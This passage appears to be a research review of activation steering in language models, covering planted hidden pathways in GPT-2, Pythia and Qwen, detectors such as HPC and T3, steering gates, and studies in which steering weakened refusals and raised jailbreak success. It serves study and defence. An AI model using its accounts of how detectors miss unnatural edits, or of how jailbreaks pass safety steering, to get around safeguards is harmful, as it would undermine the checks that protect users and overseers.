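*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a clear case in which leaving the natural region does distort the output. A model predicts numbers from a bell curve, and its activations follow a curved path as the centre of the bell moves from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 passes through a point where the predictions centre on 500, but they are far more spread out than the model's natural predictions for 500. The damage here comes from cutting across a known curve, so the result doesn't show that all distance is harmful.

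### Differences that later layers ignore

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish between harmless and "pernicious" departures from the natural distribution of activations. They write about interpretability research, in which scientists edit activations to learn how a model works. An edit that puts the model in an unnatural state may reveal little about how it normally works.

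An edit can easily move an activation outside the natural region, even when every coordinate comes from a natural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1,0) and (0,1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes always contain such combinations of their points. Methods that change some coordinates and keep the rest, as GAPS does with neurons, can therefore produce activations outside the natural region.

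The edited point in the example is new, but that doesn't mean it does harm. If the later layers use only the sign of each coordinate, they treat (1,1) the same as (0.5,0.5), which is well inside the disc.

Grant and colleagues make this precise with the behavioural null-space. Let ψ be everything the model computes from this layer onwards, and let X be a set of activations. The null-space contains the changes that never affect the result:

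$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for every } x\in X\}$$

Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two coordinates. Adding (1000, −1000) to them then leaves the output unchanged, although it moves the activation by more than 1,400. Any of the distance measures described earlier could flag this harmless edit as extreme.

### An edit that wakes a silent unit

A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an edit. Grant and colleagues build a small circuit in which ordinary difference-of-means steering does this. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

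- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

Each unit replaces a negative result with 0. The circuit adds the three outputs and returns "A" if the total is above 0, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Distance to nearest natural A |
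|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Steering changes both answers to "A". In the first case it works only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural activations. In the second case it works through unit 1, which also produces natural "A" answers. The two steered activations are equally far from the nearest natural "A" activation, so nearest-neighbour distance doesn't distinguish them.

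Moving the steered activations back to the closest point on the line between the two natural A activations doesn't help either. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, and its total is 0. The correction removes the hidden pathway, but it also undoes the steering, including in the case that used a normal unit.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", to the circuit, and it becomes more likely as a context value rises. With the first steered activation, the answer changes from "A" to "C" once that value passes 0.75. Natural activations don't give "C" at any value up to 1. A developer who tested the steering only in contexts below 0.75 would find nothing wrong.

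They propose training interventions to stay closer to natural activations, and this helped in a small artificial network. Across 30 runs, interventions that strayed further from natural activations during training were less accurate on new classes, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But they point out that reducing distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway and doesn't eliminate that risk.

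### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Nobody knows which edits to a real model work through hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' main tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

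Each altered model had 24 planted units. A unit stays at 0 unless its input exceeds the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so the model answers those prompts as before. An edit to an earlier activation can push the input over that limit, and the unit then affects the answer.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions over 928 configurations. Some used ordinary steering, adding a difference of means at up to five times its length. Others copied in the activation from the opposite prompt, or used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to switch the answer. They then reran each intervention with the planted units switched off. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the units on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

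They tested whether distance at the edited layer could distinguish these cases from the other successful edits. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across both tasks and all four kinds of planted pathway.

| Model | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.47 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.53 | 0.44–0.69 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.62 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20–0.32 | 0.28–0.50 |

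Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, below chance for every model, and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance was useful on GPT-2 but mostly below chance on Qwen. The exact scores are unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, some detectors' scores changed by as much as 0.21.

Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit.

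Distance did better when the test included edits that failed to change the answer. The label was also different, recording whether planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Larger edits are more likely to set off the planted units, so distance carries some information when edits vary widely in size, but much less when all the edits worked.

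Distance-based detectors also flag harmless changes. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At that setting, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged 95% of harmless null-space changes, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all of them.

### Testing the later layers instead

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the edit. For each later neuron, it records the range of values found in natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the edited run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

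$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural }|D|}$$

D is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. If D is 3 after the edit, 1 when the neurons are held in range, and typically 4 in natural runs, then HPC is 0.5. A change in the null space of the later layers gives an HPC of 0, however large the change is.

HPC reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. HPC is designed to detect exactly this, so Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. The harder test spreads the pathway over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

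| Model | Range limits, "he/she" | Range limits, "is/are" | With projection, "he/she" | With projection, "is/are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The projection version first moves each later layer's activity towards its 30 nearest natural examples. It helped considerably on the two Pythia models and on one Qwen task, but no detector worked reliably on Qwen's "he" or "she" task. HPC also needs a choice between known answers to define its ranges, so it doesn't transfer directly to open-ended text.

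Keeping activity in later layers natural can also change which mechanism an edit uses. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 with planted pathways. When those pathways pushed neurons out of range, nearly all of DAS's successes relied on them. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This penalty is also a distance, but it applies to the edit's effects instead of the edited activation.

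### How much the planted pathways prove

The benchmark shows what distance can miss if a hidden pathway exists, but not that such pathways are common. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted successful edits with an HPC above 1, which means the edits relied heavily on out-of-range activity. With the standard methods, including difference-of-means steering, the share was at most 0.8% for every model and task.

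Liu and Chen found one exception when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task had an HPC above 1 when they excluded one principal component and the direction that unrestricted DAS had found. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes did. The Qwen edits that relied on out-of-range activity lay 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as edits that copied in a whole activation at the same place. So distance was informative in the only suspicious cases found in a real model.

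These checks can't rule out pathways made of unusual combinations. Among the successes in the altered models that relied on the wrong mechanism, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of those that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept neurons in range.

The label also concerns how the model reached its answer, and the answer was the intended one in every wrong-mechanism success. Using the wrong mechanism is a serious error for a scientist studying how the model normally chooses a pronoun, but it may not matter to a developer who only wants the other pronoun. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural computation can be fine if the claim is only that an edit controls behaviour. They didn't measure whether the edits made longer text incoherent, unsafe or less accurate, so their results don't contradict the idea that very distant activations produce bad text.

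### The evidence from fluency

Steering experiments measure that kind of harm more directly, and their results support staying close to natural activations. Luo and colleagues used GLP to get more of the wanted concept at the same fluency, and Wurgaft and colleagues got more natural outputs by following the curve of natural activations. The COBRAS ablations are weaker evidence because the gate protected accuracy in mathematics by removing most of the edit.

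*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that a set of guards made steered text more fluent, and credits them with keeping activations near natural ones. Some of the guards limit the activation's length or the strength of a feature. Another is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already produced and doesn't act on the activations. Since the test switched all the guards on or off together, the penalty could account for much of the improvement.

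The fluency results and the planted-pathway results can both be right. Limiting distance is a sensible way to prevent the collapse that very strong steering causes. But among moderate edits that leave the text readable, there is little reason to expect the one closest to natural activations to be the best. A direct test would compare edits of the same length that bring out the concept equally well but end at different distances from them.

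### Does leaving the natural region make steering unreliable?

Steering can also make the wanted answer less likely while the text stays fluent. Braun lists four possible reasons. The edit may push activations off the manifold or disturb other features. A single direction may be too simple for the behaviour. Different prompts may need different strengths. Activations may also be arranged differently in new contexts.

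His results mainly support the explanation that one direction is too simple. He found the link with scattered "with minus without" differences described earlier, and he also found that steering was less reliable when the two groups of activations were poorly separated along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis about separation.

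The lengths of the vectors are evidence against the off-manifold explanation. The individual differences had similar lengths for all the behaviours, but when they point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. An individual difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. At the same multiplier, the unreliable vectors therefore moved activations less than half as far as the reliable ones, whereas one would expect them to move activations farther if distance were the main cause of the failures.

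Rewriting the training prompts didn't stop steering from moving many samples the wrong way. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples, and in every format between 29% and 43% of samples moved the wrong way. Vectors built from different formats for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

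Braun didn't measure how far the steered activations were from natural ones, and his evidence is correlational. His multiple-choice format can show when steering pushes the model in the wrong direction, but not when the model loses coherence over a paragraph.

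## Whether familiar activations mean safe behaviour

A developer might call a steered model safe because its text stays fluent, it keeps abilities unrelated to the steering, it reaches answers through its usual mechanism, or it behaves well. Keeping activations close to a reference set can help preserve fluency and unrelated abilities. Whether it helps the model behave well depends on what the developer puts in the set.

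### Four meanings of "safe"

A distance constraint does most for fluency, provided that it applies to the activation after the edit, as it does in IDS and GLP.

To protect unrelated abilities, a gate must read the prompt before the edit, as in COBRAS. Even then, prompts that resemble the fitting data get much less protection. Dalili and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness and tested whether it still ranked correct answers to Natural Questions items above wrong ones. At a coverage of 0.7, the support gate let through half of the steering on these questions, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.6%. At a coverage of 0.9, accuracy fell to 60.3%, a loss of 6.8 points, compared with 5.1 on the much less familiar GSM8K problems.

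Distance is a poor guide to whether the model used its own mechanism. In the tests with planted pathways, successful edits that relied on the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than those that relied on the right one.

Distance from known activations can indicate whether a model is behaving well only if the developer builds the reference set from examples of good behaviour, and only if bad behaviour produces activations that lie away from those examples.

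### Natural activations behind bad answers

All of an unsteered model's answers, including the bad ones, come from natural activations. Dalili and colleagues' unsteered Llama-3.1-8B answered only 45.1% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) put jailbreaks, texts written to get around a model's refusals, in front of harmful requests. The safety score of the unsteered, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 to 55 out of 100.

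GLP was trained without labels for good or bad conduct, so nothing in its training marks malice as unnatural. In the "evil" persona test, the correction brought out more of the persona at equal fluency. When asked about digital privacy, the steered model produced a muddled boast about its supreme knowledge without the correction. With the correction and stronger steering, it wrote a grammatical and menacing sentence about listening to people's screams. Luo and colleagues consider GLP's safety risks minimal because it generates only activations, not text or images, but those activations go straight back into a language model that generates text.

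IDS is equally neutral, because its user chooses the target behaviour. Vogels and colleagues present it as a way to make safety interventions stronger without losing coherence, but it does the same for harmful interventions. In one of their examples, they steered Gemma-2-2B towards compliance and asked it for help misusing a prescription drug. The model gave a fluent, usable answer with IDS, whereas with MERA its text broke down into repeated fragments and was less dangerous as a result.

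The reference set for this test explains the result. Vogels and colleagues mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions, and the prompts the model naturally complied with must have been mostly harmless, since these models usually refuse harmful requests. IDS therefore gets the model to answer a harmful request by moving the request's activation in among those of harmless prompts.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar but unintended shift. Steering for a benign purpose moved the activations of harmful prompts towards regions typical of harmless requests, even though the prompts were as harmful as before. This reduced the margin between the two.

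Steering can accidentally make a model much less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering systematically weakened their safety training. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80%. The audit didn't compare edits by their distance from natural activations, so it can't show whether shorter or more natural edits would have done less damage.

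### What a closed gate costs

When steering is used to prevent harmful answers, a gate that turns it off for unfamiliar prompts also turns it off for unfamiliar harmful prompts.

Suppose a developer steers a chatbot towards refusing harmful requests, and that 100,000 prompts arrive.

- Of these, 90,000 are familiar and 10,000 are unfamiliar.
- Harmful requests make up 1% of the familiar prompts and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Without steering, the model would answer all of them.
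- The average gate is 0.85 on familiar prompts and 0.07 on unfamiliar ones. These are the values that Dalili and colleagues measured for Llama on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.
- Full steering prevents 80% of harmful answers and spoils 30% of the answers to unfamiliar harmless prompts. Both effects shrink in proportion to the gate.

The model answers 900 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) = 288 of the 900 harmful familiar prompts and 500 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.07) = 472 of the 500 harmful unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar prompts therefore produce 62% of the harmful answers, although they make up only a tenth of the traffic.

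The developer could treat the unfamiliar prompts in other ways.

| Policy for the 10,000 unfamiliar prompts | Harmful requests answered (of 500) | Harmless requests spoiled or refused (of 9,500) | Prompts a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the gate close | 472 | 200 | 0 |
| Steer at full strength | 100 | 2,850 | 0 |
| Refuse them all | 0 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Hand them all to a person | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

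The last row assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that users are willing to wait.

Choosing between the first two rows is a matter of how much worse a harmful answer is than a spoiled harmless one. Let q be the share of unfamiliar prompts that are harmful, e the share of harmful answers that full steering prevents, and d the share of harmless answers that it spoils. Full steering is the better policy if a harmful answer is more than R times as bad as a spoiled one, where

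$$R=\frac{(1-q)\,d}{q\,e}$$

With the numbers above, R is about 7. If only one unfamiliar prompt in a thousand is harmful, R rises to about 375. Keeping the gate closed could then be reasonable for an edit that prevents rude answers, but not for one that prevents help with weapons.

If attackers discover that strange prompts switch off the safety edit, they will write more of them, and the share q will rise. A developer who estimates q from ordinary traffic will then underestimate it. However, the example counts only harmful requests that the unsteered model would answer. If the model's training already makes it refuse nearly all harmful requests, a closed gate does little harm.

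Some steering makes a model more permissive, for example by reducing refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Closing the gate is then the cautious choice, because it turns the steering off and restores the model's usual refusals. A gate that turns steering off for unfamiliar prompts is only as safe on those prompts as the unsteered model, so the developer has to decide for each edit whether an unfamiliar prompt is more dangerous with the edit or without it.

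Refusing every unfamiliar prompt suits a product with a narrow purpose, as when CAST restricts a model to one subject. A general assistant that did this would be useless to anyone with an unusual question.

A classifier can reduce the amount of human review by first picking out the suspicious prompts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unfamiliar prompts are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A person then reads 1,400 prompts instead of 10,000, and the classifier misses 50 harmful ones. However, error rates measured on familiar prompts may underestimate how often the classifier is wrong on unfamiliar ones.

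Some methods could also reduce the harm of a false alarm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering towards constructive alternatives instead of flat refusals, so a user with a harmless request might still get something useful. It also describes AlphaSteer, a method that learns an edit under a constraint meant to leave benign prompts unaffected while causing refusals on malicious ones. This constraint reverses the default in COBRAS, because the edit leaves a prompt alone if it resembles known benign prompts and may well act on an unfamiliar one.

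Dalili and colleagues tested their gates only with truthfulness steering, so it is unknown how much protection a closed gate would remove in practice. They caution that support gating "does not guarantee safe behavior".

### Using distance from safe prompts as a warning

The best case for familiarity as a safety signal comes from *Trust The Typical*, in which Ganguly and colleagues treat harmful prompts as outliers from ordinary, safe ones. They argue that a list of known attacks will always be incomplete, while a developer can describe acceptable use in advance. Their detector, T3, never trains on a harmful example. It works as follows:

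1. Three separate text-embedding models each turn the prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. In each embedding, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, using its neighbours among the other prompts under test.
3. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any reference ball, and how many such balls contain it. It also records what share of the reference prompts fall inside the new prompt's ball, and whether any do.
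4. A density model learns the usual values of these twelve numbers from safe prompts and flags prompts with unusual values. One version uses a mixture of Gaussians, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe examples.

The reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions for chatbots. The table compares the SVM version with DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. "False alarms" is the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

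| Source of harmful text | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms (%) | DuoGuard, AUROC | DuoGuard, false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.994 | 2.0 | 0.827 | 75.2 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5 | 0.895 | 61.7 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3 | 0.824 | 93.3 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4 | 0.682 | 99.0 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6 | 0.853 | 80.6 |
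| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6 | 0.842 | 78.1 |

T3 does extremely well on offensive language and hate speech. On BeaverTails and XSTest it does little better than guessing, and DuoGuard ranks the texts much more accurately.

Part of T3's success may come from differences unrelated to harm. The safe examples in each test come from the chatbot instructions, while the harmful ones come from a different dataset. Abusive comments differ from instructions in style, length and purpose as well as in offensiveness, so a detector could separate the two without detecting the offence. The language results have the same problem. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages, but its safe examples were in English, so a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also score well on toxic Japanese. A distance-based monitor did flag nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations described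 earlier.

OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmless requests look dangerous. The Gaussian version of T3 had a false-alarm rate of 22% on this benchmark, compared with 44% for DuoGuard and 15% for Llama Guard 3, another trained classifier. T3 is competitive on these requests, but its advantage is much smaller than on hate speech.

Two of the four measurements depend on which other prompts are under test. A harmful prompt tested with similar ones gets a small ball that probably contains no safe reference prompts. The same prompt could get a larger ball and look more normal if it were tested among ordinary prompts. Results from a batch of attacks may therefore overstate how well T3 would catch a single attack.

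### The reference set decides what counts as unsafe

Ganguly and colleagues' tests show how much T3 depends on safe reference data. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses, using the preferred responses as the safe reference and the rejected ones as the harmful cases. T3's AUROC was about 0.5, and no other method did significantly better. The preferred responses contained a lot of toxic text, including lists of profanities, so toxicity was typical of the reference set.

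They attribute the failure to this contamination, but the two texts in each pair were also nearly identical. Some differed by a single word, and the cosine similarity within a pair was above 0.95. A clean reference set might not have helped much, because two nearly identical texts will be almost equally far from any reference set.

The HILL attack makes harmful instructions look innocent by rewriting them as a student's questions. With the curated reference set, T3 separated these from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. This is good evidence that a harmless tone doesn't always make a request typical. But it comes from one attack with a recognisable style, and a different disguise might be harder to detect.

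Ganguly and colleagues report that when the reference set consists of mathematics problems, nearly every method separates them from texts about philosophy, literature or cooking. A detector with this reference set flags a harmless cooking question because the developer defined acceptable use as mathematics. That definition suits a mathematics tutor but not a general assistant.

A developer could build a suitable set of safe examples for each application, since T3's AUROC levelled off at roughly 0.9 with about 1,000 examples. The difficulty is covering everything that legitimate users might ask.

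A gate for safety steering could use this kind of distance in the opposite way from COBRAS, steering more strongly the farther a prompt is from a set of safe prompts. The two rules conflict when a prompt is unlike both the safe prompts and the data used to fit the steering vector, because the case for intervening is strong but the vector is least reliable. Refusing the prompt or sending it to human review avoids the conflict, since neither depends on the vector. T3 measures distance in separate text embeddings, so a gate that used the steered model's own activations would need new tests.

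### Harmful requests that look familiar

A warning based on distance fails if a harmful request produces activations similar to those of a safe one. Goyal and Daumé found signs of this while testing how precisely steering changes a model. They steered the model to reduce refusals of harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether it kept its fluency and general abilities, and whether it still refused harmful requests, both when they were made openly and when a jailbreak was used.

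The researchers compared five ways of building the steering vector, including a difference of means. To protect legitimate refusals, they added harmful requests with refusals to the examples of wanted behaviour. One method, partial orthogonalisation, also removes the vector's component along the direction for legitimate refusals. They chose the steering strength that maximised compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking questions minus compliance with harmful ones.

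The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, and 100 is the safest. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Openly harmful, unsteered | Openly harmful, change | With jailbreak, unsteered | With jailbreak, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
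| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

The models mostly kept their general abilities. The clear exception was a vector trained directly on example answers, which cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. The models also kept refusing openly harmful requests fairly reliably. But every method made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Even partial orthogonalisation, which is designed with the most care to preserve genuine refusals, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety against jailbreaks by 25 points.

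A developer who checked only fluency, exam scores and ordinary harmful requests would have approved most of these edits. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem outside refusals when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models became better at using relevant information, but irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more.

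To explain the jailbreak results, Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations at the last prompt token along their first two principal components. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without jailbreaks did. The steering direction increases compliance near the harmless requests, so it also increases compliance with the jailbreaks.

A gate that allows permissive steering only near the activations of harmless requests might therefore also allow it on a jailbreak whose activation is close to them. A gate that adds safety steering only far from those activations might fail to add it on the same prompt.

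The plot doesn't settle whether this would happen, because two principal components leave out most of an activation and a jailbreak could be highly unusual in the omitted directions. Long jailbreaks also differ from ordinary requests in format, which the gates in COBRAS may detect. T3's success against HILL suggests that some disguised requests can still be detected, though that test used a different attack and different representations. Goyal and Daumé didn't test a gate, but measuring the nearest-neighbour distance of their jailbreak prompts in the full activation space would be a simple way to find out whether one could have helped.

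Another possible remedy is to add known jailbreaks to the fitting data, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not generalise to new attacks. A distance gate may also miss new attacks if its developer adjusts the threshold to catch known jailbreaks.
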